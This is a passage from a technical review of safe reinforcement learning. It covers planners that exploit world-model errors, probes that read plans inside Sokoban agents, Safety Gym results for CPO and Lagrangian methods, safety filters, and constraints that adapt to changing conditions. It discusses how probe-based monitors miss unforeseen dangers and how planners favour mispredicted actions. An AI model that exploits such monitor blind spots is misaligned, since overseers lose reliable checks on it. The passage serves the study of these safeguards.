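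Suppose the robot compares 100 routes that each take 60 seconds, and its model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The lowest prediction will average about 47 seconds. With 10,000 routes, it will average about 41 seconds, but the trip will still take 60. The problem is worse in practice because optimisation favours unfamiliar actions whose outcomes the model predicts badly, as happened with the agent trained inside an imitation of Doom.

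Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how success changes over successive rounds of planning with published world models that predict what a camera will see. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process for 30 rounds. They carried out the current best plan after every round. In a task that required moving through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved.

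Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems in this way, and the other six lost at most 8%. These figures come from single plans carried out to the end. Robots that replan every few steps can correct some errors, but replanning did not remove the problem in every task.

One common remedy is to penalise uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

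Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers often train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as u. Suppose the robot's model predicts 60 seconds for the familiar route, with an uncertainty of 2, and 45 seconds for a shortcut over a wet floor, with an uncertainty of 10. The shortcut really takes 90 seconds. With λ = 3, the penalised times are 66 and 75 seconds, so the robot takes the familiar route.

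*MOPO* (2020) proves that, with a valid estimate of the error, this method finds a policy about as good as the best one that stays where the model is accurate. If all the models make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the estimate is invalid. For example, with an uncertainty of 3 instead of 10, the wet shortcut would score 54 and be chosen. The penalty can also exclude good plans, such as a dry shortcut that really takes 50 seconds but scores 74 if its uncertainty is 8.

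Another remedy is to keep simulated runs, or rollouts, short. If a model has a 2% chance of a serious error at each step, a 5-step rollout avoids serious errors 90% of the time, and a 100-step rollout only 13%. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start many short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited and train the policy on the results. Their first theoretical bound was so pessimistic that, by its measure, the best choice was not to use the model at all. They justified short rollouts by measuring how well the model predicted the results of new policies. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed length, which ignores differences in the model's reliability between regions of the state space, and ends each rollout where the model becomes unreliable. With short rollouts, the agent relies on its value estimates for an action's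 later consequences, and these can also be wrong.

Developers can also retrain the model on the trajectories that the planner produces, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes. Tian and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a consistency check. A small network infers the actions that would connect each pair of successive predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. With this check, success in the wall task rose from 39% to 76%.

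### Finding plans inside a network

An agent may also plan without a separate world model, so an inspector has to look for the plan in the agent's network. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent for such tasks without giving it a world model or search procedure. Its network has a grid-shaped memory that matches the board and updates this memory several times before each move.

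Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans in this network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the network's internal activations. For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Successful probes show that the activations contain this information, but not that the agent uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the activations to represent a different plan. The agent's behaviour changed to follow the new plan, which is much stronger evidence that the agent uses this information than the probes alone.

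Extra computation improves these plans. Bush and colleagues found that the plans emerged in training along with the agent's ability to benefit from more computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar network whose plan predicted actions about 50 steps ahead and grew longer and better over the first few steps. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute before the first irreversible push. Training rewarded this habit, but someone who saw only the behaviour might mistake it for a fault.

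Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some parts of the memory each represent one direction. High activation at a square in the "right" part means the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. The network's connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values mark obstacles. The connections also encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model that nobody built in.

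### When an agent must have a world model

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some agents must have learned a model of their environment. The theorem applies to an agent that observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. If its chance of achieving each goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step goals is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance, its choices contain enough information to recover an approximate model of the environment's transition probabilities.

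Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels slip on 2 moves in 100, and an examiner offers it a choice between two goals for its next 100 moves, "at most k slips" and "more than k slips". For k = 1, "more than k slips" is more likely to be achieved, with a chance of about 60%. For k = 2, "at most k slips" is more likely, at about 68%. A robot that chooses well therefore switches goals between these values, which shows the examiner that its choices reflect a slip rate of about 2%, without the robot reporting that rate or the examiner inspecting its network.

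The requirement to do well on every goal is demanding. Nayebi's proofs need only good average performance, and they also cover agents that sometimes act at random or see only part of the state. But when an agent can't see the full state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so even an excellent agent may not have identified the real one. The theorem also concerns only whether an agent knows the consequences of its actions, not whether it judges them well. KataGo, for example, had the exact rules of Go and still misjudged the rings.

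### Inspection as a safety check

For a small puzzle agent, inspection could already support a useful monitor that reads the planned pushes and stops the agent before it pushes a box into a corner. Extending this to a warehouse robot is much harder. The Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board, and researchers knew which facts to look for. A robot that works from camera images has no such matching layout, and a probe, like a shield, covers only the dangers its designer thought of. Richens and colleagues suggest recovering world models from capable agents to improve safety, but say this needs methods that scale better.

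A probe is also a trained model and can fail in rare states, where a monitor would be most useful. Even a correct reading shows only what the agent predicts will happen. In Tian and colleagues' wall task, the predicted cost was almost useless for telling failing plans from successful ones, because the model predicted success for both. A planned route to the end of a CoinRun level also doesn't show whether the agent's goal is the coin.

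Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on ring positions with its activity on nearly identical positions in which one stone broke the ring. They found that the difference was concentrated in a few parts of one layer. This may help explain the weakness, but they knew which positions to compare only because the adversary had already found them.

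## Experiments that measure constrained training and safety filters

A neural network trained on a limited number of episodes may not meet the assumptions behind the proofs about constraints and shields, so researchers test these methods in simulators and count how often the agent does something unsafe.

### Counting unsafe steps

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

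The benchmark has three robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target. It should avoid dangerous patches of floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route. Each combination of robot and task has two levels of difficulty, the second with many more obstacles, which makes 18 constrained environments.

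The cost is 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

They measured the cost of the finished policy separately from the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Suppose a robot has 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first half of training and none afterwards. The finished policy has no unsafe steps, but the cost rate is 0.05, twice the limit. Even a run that stays exactly at the limit has 250,000 unsafe steps over the 10 million steps used to train Point and Car. Those steps do no harm in a simulator, but a warehouse could not accept them from a robot that learns on the job.

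### The method with the stronger theory

The 2019 tests included two ordinary policy-gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, which do not penalize safety violations. Both keep each update to the policy small. Ray and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian version of each, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training.

The remaining method was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. At every update, CPO calculates a new penalty from estimates of how a small change to the policy will affect reward and cost. In theory, it nearly meets the cost limit at every update, a guarantee that Lagrangian methods lack.

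These are the averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO:

| Method | Return | Finished policy's cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and PPO takes 85, CPO's score of 0.59 means it takes about 60. CPO exceeded the limit by a wide margin, while the simpler Lagrangian methods nearly met it. These findings contradicted the 2017 results.

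Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than those in earlier tests. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version of CPO used. Lagrangian methods rely on approximations too, but they may tolerate errors better because the penalty weight keeps rising while the measured cost is too high.

Feng's 2025 MIT thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, gives a more general explanation of why constrained methods exceed their safety limits. They seek the highest reward at every update, which pushes the policy up to the limit, where a small estimation error can take it over. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps and the estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. A method that aims for 25 will exceed the limit about half the time, and one that aims for 20 will exceed it about 16%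 of the time. Feng's algorithm, which becomes more cautious when a violation is likely, reduced violations by up to 99% compared with leading methods, with similar task performance.

The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost about 70% of the return. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although PPO had learned to walk the same robot to its goals. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that breaks it, so a robot that never moves ranks above one that completes every task but exceeds the limit with 26 unsafe steps.

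### Later comparisons

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark on newer software in *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding robots, tasks, camera input and environments with several agents. They also wrote new versions of the algorithms. On four navigation tasks, their version of CPO had a cost of 1.1 to 1.75 times the limit, compared with 2 to 3.65 times for OpenAI's version. Their version also earned less reward, much less on two of the tasks, so some of the improvement may simply come from more cautious behavior.

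On the 20 navigation tasks in their main comparison, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each ended above the limit in 12, and PPO-Lagrangian in six. The 2019 gap between CPO and Lagrangian training therefore seems to depend partly on the code and the choice of tasks. None of the eight constrained methods reliably stayed within the limit, and they exceeded it in 87 of the 160 combinations of method and task.

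Results were much better on six tasks in which a robot had to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. The same eight methods broke the limit in four of the 48 combinations of method and task. Compared with PPO, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Ji and colleagues associate the unstable results on navigation tasks with the greater randomness of those tasks. The cost is harder to estimate when the layout changes every episode than when the robot runs on a straight track.

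They also found that the cost swings more widely around the limit during training with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO. One remedy is to set the weight of the cost penalty with a PID controller, which responds to the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. With the controller, the cost spent less time far above the limit during training, but the final policy still broke the limit on 11 of the 20 navigation tasks.

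Ray and colleagues pointed out that a standard model-free method that keeps no record of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. An agent with a world model can have some of those experiences in simulation. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combines a Lagrangian multiplier with planning in a learned world model that predicts both reward and cost. It reached almost zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks using only camera images, and its developers believe it was the first method to do so. This result applies to the trained policy, and the agent has to learn each task separately.

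*RECREG* (October 2026) reports newer scores for two of the Point robot's tasks. It compares DreamerV3, an unconstrained world-model agent, with a Lagrangian method and two shielding methods.

| Method | Return, level 1 | Violation rate, level 1 | Return, level 2 | Violation rate, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 22.2 | 5.6% | 20.6 | 18.8% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% | 12.7 | 3.4% |
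| AMBS (shield) | 16.7 | 0.4% | 6.4 | 1.3% |
| DEEP-RECREG (shield) | 17.3 | 0.5% | 7.9 | 2.1% |

On level 1, the shields removed more than 90% of the violations and reduced the return by about a quarter. On level 2, they reduced the return by more than 60%, and violation rates were still 1% to 2%. The differences between the two shields are small compared with the variation between runs.

These scores only loosely replace the 2019 ones, because papers often change the test. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses modified Safety Gym tasks to speed up training. This is fair to the methods it compares, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those in other papers. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its method with ten others on level 2 tasks, reports the probability that a policy is safe, and flags methods that fall below 50%. A policy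 with a few unsafe steps in every episode scores zero on that measure, even though it meets an average limit of 25.

### Training behind a filter

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety need not reduce performance, although the large loss of return on level 2 suggests that it always does. A safety filter is similar to a shield, but it works directly on continuous quantities such as speed and distance instead of on a coarse model with finitely many states.

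As with shields, a state is safe if some policy can avoid failure forever from there, and an action is safe if it always leads to another safe state. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. A perfect filter always carries out a safe action and never changes an action that is safe. It is therefore the most permissive filter that prevents every failure.

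Oh and colleagues prove that such a filter, like the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, prevents every failure during training and preserves the learning algorithm's convergence guarantee if the algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. They also prove that if the learned policy's return is within ε of the best possible return behind the filter, the policy and filter together achieve a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

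The proof of the last claim rests on one equation:

$$\max_{a}\left[r(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right]$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action, and the filter replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. On the right, the agent chooses only among safe actions. Because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, the robot can carry out exactly the same actions in both cases, so the best achievable return must also be the same.

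The theorem's benchmark is the best safe policy, which can perform worse than the best policy overall. A filter that rules out every collision also rules out the warehouse robot's shortcut through the staff walkway, so the theorem guarantees 20 deliveries an hour rather than the 22 possible with the shortcut.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time. Its strongest assumption is that a perfect filter exists and the designer has it.

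### Zero violations, and what came before them

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy solely to keep the robot safe, and to estimate how safe each state is. They couldn't compute a perfect filter because exact methods handle at most about six continuous state variables, and the robot's observations have 72 variables in the first task and 40 in the second.

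One filter switches to the fallback when this estimate predicts danger. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops without hitting anything. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this check is reliable as long as the simulation is accurate.

With the simulating filter, the robot had no violations in five training runs on either task. With the estimate-based filter, it had some violations, but fewer than with CPO or an ordinary learner whose episode ended at the first violation. On the goal task, both filtered agents matched the ordinary learner's return. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter earned a higher return than all the others, perhaps because the filter kept it from wasting time on crashes.

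The comparison with CPO is less informative than it looks. CPO learns slowly, and training on the goal task lasted 100,000 steps, a hundredth of what Ray and colleagues used for the Car robot. When Oh and colleagues let CPO run until it converged, it reached the same return on that task. They also say that all the methods had networks of equal capacity, but the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two layers of 256 for the others.

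The count of zero violations also excludes the 2 million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained, according to the extended version. A designer can reuse one filter for many tasks if the dynamics and the hazards stay the same, so the early violations might be acceptable if they happen only once, in a simulator. They would still be unacceptable if the only place to train the fallback were a real warehouse.

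### A filter for unknown dynamics

Both filters in these tests were built using a simulator, and the better one also ran the simulator before every action. If the dynamics aren't known well enough to simulate, the designer has to choose between a filter that is certainly safe and one that is permissive.

Suppose the warehouse robot needs 2 metres to stop on a good floor and 4 metres on a bad one, and the designer doesn't know which floors are bad. A filter with a 4-metre margin is safe on every floor but wastes 2 metres of space on good ones. By the same argument as before, training behind this filter loses no performance compared with the best policy that keeps the 4-metre margin, but a policy with information about the floor could do better. A 2-metre margin would avoid the wasted space but cause collisions on bad floors.

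The robot could start with the cautious filter and relax it as it collects data on how well it brakes. As Oh and colleagues note, such methods generally need a rough model, a region known to be safe and a backup controller. The guarantees hold only with high probability, since data about braking on dry concrete can't rule out a patch of oil.

Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, describes Triple-Q, an algorithm that needs neither a model nor a simulator and provably has zero constraint violations. It estimates reward and cost separately and keeps a running tally of past violations that makes it more cautious. But its constraint limits only an average, so individual steps can still be unsafe, and a filter would have to prevent them.

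### Splitting a long task into short ones

Long tasks are also harder because an agent's estimates of reward and cost become less reliable the further away its goal is. The second half of Feng's thesis divides the work between a planner and a learned policy. The planner links nearby subgoals into a route, and the policy only has to reach each one safely.

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also from MIT, applies this design to teams of robots. The system joins places the agent has visited into a graph. One learned network estimates the distance between two places, and another estimates the cost of travelling between them. A search algorithm then finds a route through the graph, and the policy follows it one waypoint at a time. In the warehouse, the graph might contain a 60-step link through the staff walkway with a high estimated cost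 and an 80-step detour with a low one. The planner can choose the detour even though the policy does not plan that far ahead.

Feng reports up to 74.2% less risk in two-dimensional navigation and up to 49.3% less in navigation from camera images, with success rates at least as high as those of the alternatives. Even in the best cases, about a quarter of the risk remained in two-dimensional navigation and about half in navigation from images. With several robots, the planner also has to prevent collisions between them. The success rate stayed nearly perfect but dropped slightly in larger teams, because robots had to wait at waypoints for others to pass, which made them more likely to run out of time.

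The planner doesn't have a filter's guarantee because its costs are learned estimates. A search for the lowest-cost route will favour links with underestimated costs, just as planners exploit errors in a world model.

### From the simulator to the warehouse

The hazards in Safety Gym are circles on the floor that a robot can drive across unharmed. By default, each of the robot's distance sensors detects only one kind of object, so the robot doesn't have to tell a vase from a pillar. Ray and colleagues describe the hazards as inspired by practical problems in robotics, not as exact simulations of them. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) extends such tests to operations research, also with simulated hazards.

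The benchmark also defines every unsafe event in advance and reports it without error. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that, with constraints, people still have to specify what they want, just in the cost function instead of the reward function. They reply that an agent can also learn cost functions from human judgments, and that a rule such as not hitting people should transfer between tasks better than a reward. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, since the simulator supplies the correct cost.

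Some harms, such as worn brakes or a pallet left in front of an exit, take longer than a 1,000-step episode to develop. Short tests also give little information about rare events. Five runs of 100,000 steps without a violation are compatible with a true rate of about six per million steps, if one treats the steps as independent and doesn't rely on the filter's proof. At ten steps a second, a fleet of 100 robots takes 3.6 million steps an hour, so that rate would mean more than 20 violations an hour.

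There is less evidence from physical robots. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to complex real applications, and both they and *SafeDreamer* leave physical robots to future work. Oh and colleagues cite learned filters for walking robots, manipulation and high-speed car racing, which suggests that the approach isn't confined to one benchmark. Kushwaha and colleagues mention that in 2012 Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin demonstrated guaranteed safe learning on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to stay within altitude limits. An altitude limit involves only a few state variables, so the exact methods that were infeasible for the simulated car are feasible here.

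## Experiments in which the constraints change

In most tests of safe reinforcement learning, the dynamics and the limits stay the same throughout training. In a real warehouse, both can change. If the cleaners start mopping the floor every evening and the manager redraws the zones in which the delivery robot may drive, at least four things can go wrong.

A policy can become unsafe when the dynamics change, even if the rule stays the same. For example, a robot that must not touch anyone might drive at 2 metres a second and brake when a person is 3 metres away. It needs 2 metres to stop on a dry floor but 4 metres on a wet one, so the policy is no longer safe when the floor is wet.

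Lowering a limit can put the robot in violation even though its behaviour hasn't changed. For example, a robot that has one near miss an hour is within a limit of two an hour, but exceeds the limit if the manager lowers it to one every two hours.

The manager can add or remove a rule. If aisle 4 becomes staff-only, a robot whose policy doesn't take the zone map as input will keep driving through it. If the aisle later reopens, a robot that has learned to avoid it may continue to do so, because it gets no evidence that the penalty is gone unless it enters the aisle.

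Finally, two rules can conflict. If a person steps in front of the robot on the wet floor, the only way to avoid hitting them may be to swerve into aisle 4, which another rule forbids.

### Adapting and forgetting

A learning agent needs data from the new conditions, and it collects them while following a policy that fits the old ones. Suppose the robot sets its penalty for near misses from their average rate over the last 100 hours. It has one near miss an hour on a dry floor and ten on a wet one, and the limit is two an hour. If the floor becomes wet after 100 dry hours and stays wet, the average after h hours is 1 + 0.09h, which is below the limit for 11 hours. In that time the robot has about 110 near misses and the penalty doesn't rise. A 10-hour average would pass the limit in little more than an hour, but it would also vary more by chance.

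Some algorithms handle changing constraints by restarting at intervals and discarding old data. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys such work. One algorithm, by Yuhao Ding and Javad Lavaei, allows the dynamics, rewards and constraints all to vary, but it requires an advance estimate of roughly how much they will vary, and it limits violations only in expectation. Honghao Wei and colleagues later removed the need for that estimate.

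Training on the wet floor can also make the robot forget how to drive on the dry one, because it changes the same network weights that encode that skill. If the floor is wet every evening and dry every morning, the robot may have to relearn both skills every day, with a burst of near misses each time.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, turned this into a formal requirement. While an agent learns a new task, its policy π must still satisfy two conditions on every earlier task κ:

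$$V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s) \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s) - \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad V^{C,(\kappa)}_{\pi}(s) \le d^{(\kappa)}$$

The return on the old task must stay within ε of what the best policy for that task achieved, and the cost must stay below that task's limit. The definition allows the dynamics, costs and limits to differ between tasks, but the safety rule never changed in the experiments.

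In one of them, a simulated robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer, and then do all three again, without tipping over a coffee mug that stood in the way. Each task lasted 2 million steps. Coursey and colleagues compared standard methods with their own, Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward and adds a penalty for changing important weights:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

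Here θᵢ is a weight in the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, and Fᵢ estimates how much that task depended on the weight.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Forgetting is the share of its performance gain on a task that an agent has lost when it returns to that task. Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and Safe EWC forgot little, but they had also learned little. The costs varied so much between runs that only large differences are meaningful.

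CPO's violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again the second time the button task came up, although the mug and the rule about it stayed the same throughout. An agent can evidently lose safe behavior it has learned because its task has changed. Safe EWC avoided the increase but failed most of the tasks.

The trade-off was milder for a simulated four-legged robot that had to run below a speed limit while the researchers removed and restored pairs of its legs. Safe EWC had about a third of CPO's cost and earned almost the same reward. Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting only the weights associated with low-cost behaviour, so that the network could forget unsafe behaviour. This barely reduced violations, which suggests that a network doesn't retain safe behaviour just by forgetting unsafe behaviour.

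The researchers told these agents when a task changed, an advantage the warehouse robot lacks. The limits were also soft, so the agents had to meet them only on average. Coursey and colleagues point out that an agent that must never break a limit must also never forget the relevant behaviour.

### Reacting and forecasting

Tomashevskiy's survey, which does not cover forgetting, sorts methods by how they adapt. In the warehouse, a passive method would keep the robot on dry floors, which works until the whole floor is wet. A reactive method would update the policy after the robot starts to skid. A quick method would infer from a few wheel slips that the floor is wet and switch to suitable behaviour. A proactive method would learn that the floor gets wet at six and slow the robot down before then.

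The survey also gives a reason to adapt the constraints as well as the policy. A speed limit of 40 miles an hour, set from tests in one place, can be wrong on a motorway and far too high off the road. Tomashevskiy has since proposed three proactive methods for adapting constraints, all tested on merge-v0, a simulated driving task in which a car must join a motorway in traffic.

### Adaptive safety constraints

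*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents a safety layer called LILAC+. The layer summarises current conditions in a "context", which in the driving test consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. At every step, it estimates the present context κ̂ₜ, forecasts the context H steps ahead and builds three constraints.

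A context-based constraint adjusts quantities such as the gap to the car in front. An adaptation-speed constraint becomes stricter when the context is changing faster than the agent has coped with before, which the layer measures by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{v^{\text{req}}_t}{v^{\text{cap}}_t + \epsilon}, \qquad v^{\text{req}}_t = \frac{1}{H}\,\Delta(\hat\kappa_{t+H}, \hat\kappa_t)$$

where Δ is the distance between two contexts, v^cap is the fastest recent change from which the agent recovered, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A budget constraint spreads the remaining safety budget Bₜ over the remaining Nₜ steps:

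$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{D_t\,(N_t + \epsilon)}, \qquad D_t = 1 + \beta \max(0, \rho_t - 1) + \alpha R_t$$

The divisor Dₜ grows with the predicted risk Rₜ and with any excess of ρₜ over 1, and α and β are weights. The layer replaces any action that has a predicted cost above τₜ or breaks either of the other two constraints.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a cost budget of 30 left for 300 steps. With no predicted risk, the threshold is 0.1 per step. If the forecast is for a wet floor, with R = 1, ρ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, the threshold falls to a third of that, about 0.033. The layer would then block a fast turn with a predicted cost of 0.05, which it would have allowed without the forecast.

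In the main test, under strong changes of context, an unconstrained agent had 165.10 violations and a reward of 177.56. An agent with fixed constraints had 4.76 violations and a reward of 119.48. LILAC+, which adapts its constraints, had 1.55 violations and a reward of 109.70. Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations, and adapting them removed two thirds of the rest but lowered the reward by a further 8%.

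Those were the only two baselines, so a stricter fixed constraint might also have lowered violations while losing 8% of the reward. LILAC+ kept less distance from other vehicles than the fixed constraints did, so it wasn't simply more cautious everywhere, which is weak evidence against that explanation. The reported standard deviation of 0.01 is also odd. Whole-number counts that average 1.55 must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so the reported value can be right only if each run's figure is already an average over many episodes.

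A more serious weakness is that the context detector reads the context directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows how well the constraints work when the agent knows the current conditions, which a real robot would have difficulty determining. Tomashevskiy states that the method's safety properties depend on accurate detection and prediction, and on a safe action being available.

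### Constraints from a forecast

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents FC-Goal, a method that has to infer the context. Its first component is a network that converts a short stretch of driving at the start of an episode into a list of numbers. Another network forecasts these numbers for at least ten future episodes. Because forecasts can be wrong, the system uses conformal calibration to draw a region around each one, large enough to have contained, for example, 95 of the last 100 true contexts.

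A further network predicts the car's clearance, which is its distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. It predicts a pessimistic value, one that the true clearance should fall below only in a small share q of cases. The system then simulates many short sequences of actions and keeps those that satisfy

$$\min_{k \le n}\; \inf_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_{i+k}} \left(\hat d^{(q)}(s'_{t+k}, z) - \epsilon\right) \ge 0$$

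A sequence passes only if its pessimistic clearance is at least ε at each of the next n steps, even in the worst context z in the region 𝒵. If no sequence passes, the car takes a cautious action such as braking.

If the calibration is right and a passing sequence exists, the clearance stays at or above ε for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region. This guarantee weakens as n grows. With α = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the guaranteed probability is only 85% over 10 steps. Over 100 steps, the upper bound on the chance of a violation is 105%, so the formula gives no guarantee.

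The indices in the formula are also inconsistent. The paper assumes that the context changes only between episodes, yet the filter checks the next n steps against contexts forecast for the next n episodes. The proof uses only the current episode's context, so it doesn't show what forecasting contexts for later episodes adds.

The experiments used two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network), with three random seeds each. When the context had a 50% chance of changing after each episode, unconstrained agents collided at rates of 19.1% (DQN) and 16.6% (PPO). With the safety layer, the rates were 0.95% and 0.20%. The safety layer also increased the reward in eight of the ten settings tested, perhaps because collisions reduced the reward more than caution did.

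A separate comparison, with a 30% chance of change, took the method apart:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| With forecast, without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Forecasting alone helped only a little, and the larger gain came from calibration, which leaves room for the forecast to be wrong. Even when the context never changed, the layer cut collisions from about 5.5% to 0.21%, so much of its benefit does not come from anticipating change.

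The method also reduced collisions on three other road layouts, by a reported 92% to 97%, but the summary probably swaps the results for the merging task and the motorway layout. For merging, it lists collision rates of 14.76% without the layer and 1.88% with it. For the motorway, it lists 11.76% and 0.34%, but these are the averages in the detailed results for merging. If the two rows were swapped, the reduction on the motorway was only 87%. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the work still needs stronger reactive and fixed-constraint baselines.

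### Limits based on how fast an agent recovers

A robot may know that the floor is about to get wet and still be unable to adapt in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, develops the adaptation-speed idea from LILAC+ into a method of its own. It measures the size of the coming change as the distance between the present context and the forecast one:

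$$A_t = \lVert \hat\kappa_{t+\Delta} - \hat\kappa_t \rVert_2, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{A_t}{C_{\text{adapt}} + \epsilon}$$

C_adapt comes from training records. The method collects the changes after which the agent's violations fell below a set level within a set time, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. If ρₜ is above 1, the coming change is larger than those from which the agent has reliably recovered, and the method lowers the permitted risk of an action:

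$$\tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0, \rho_t - 1)$$

Suppose the robot has recovered from changes of up to 0.8, and the forecast change from dry to wet is 1.2. Then ρ is 1.5. With τ₀ = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, the permitted risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1 before the robot has skidded. The method can also use the same signal to lower the reward for risky actions during training.

The test compared each use alone and both together over ten seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a violation in the first 1,000 steps after a context change, in the worst 1,000-step stretch, and from 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change.

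| Version | Early | Worst stretch | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Adjusted reward only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The full method had the lowest early rate, but its lead over the shield alone is well within the margin of error, and the shield alone did better on the other two measures.

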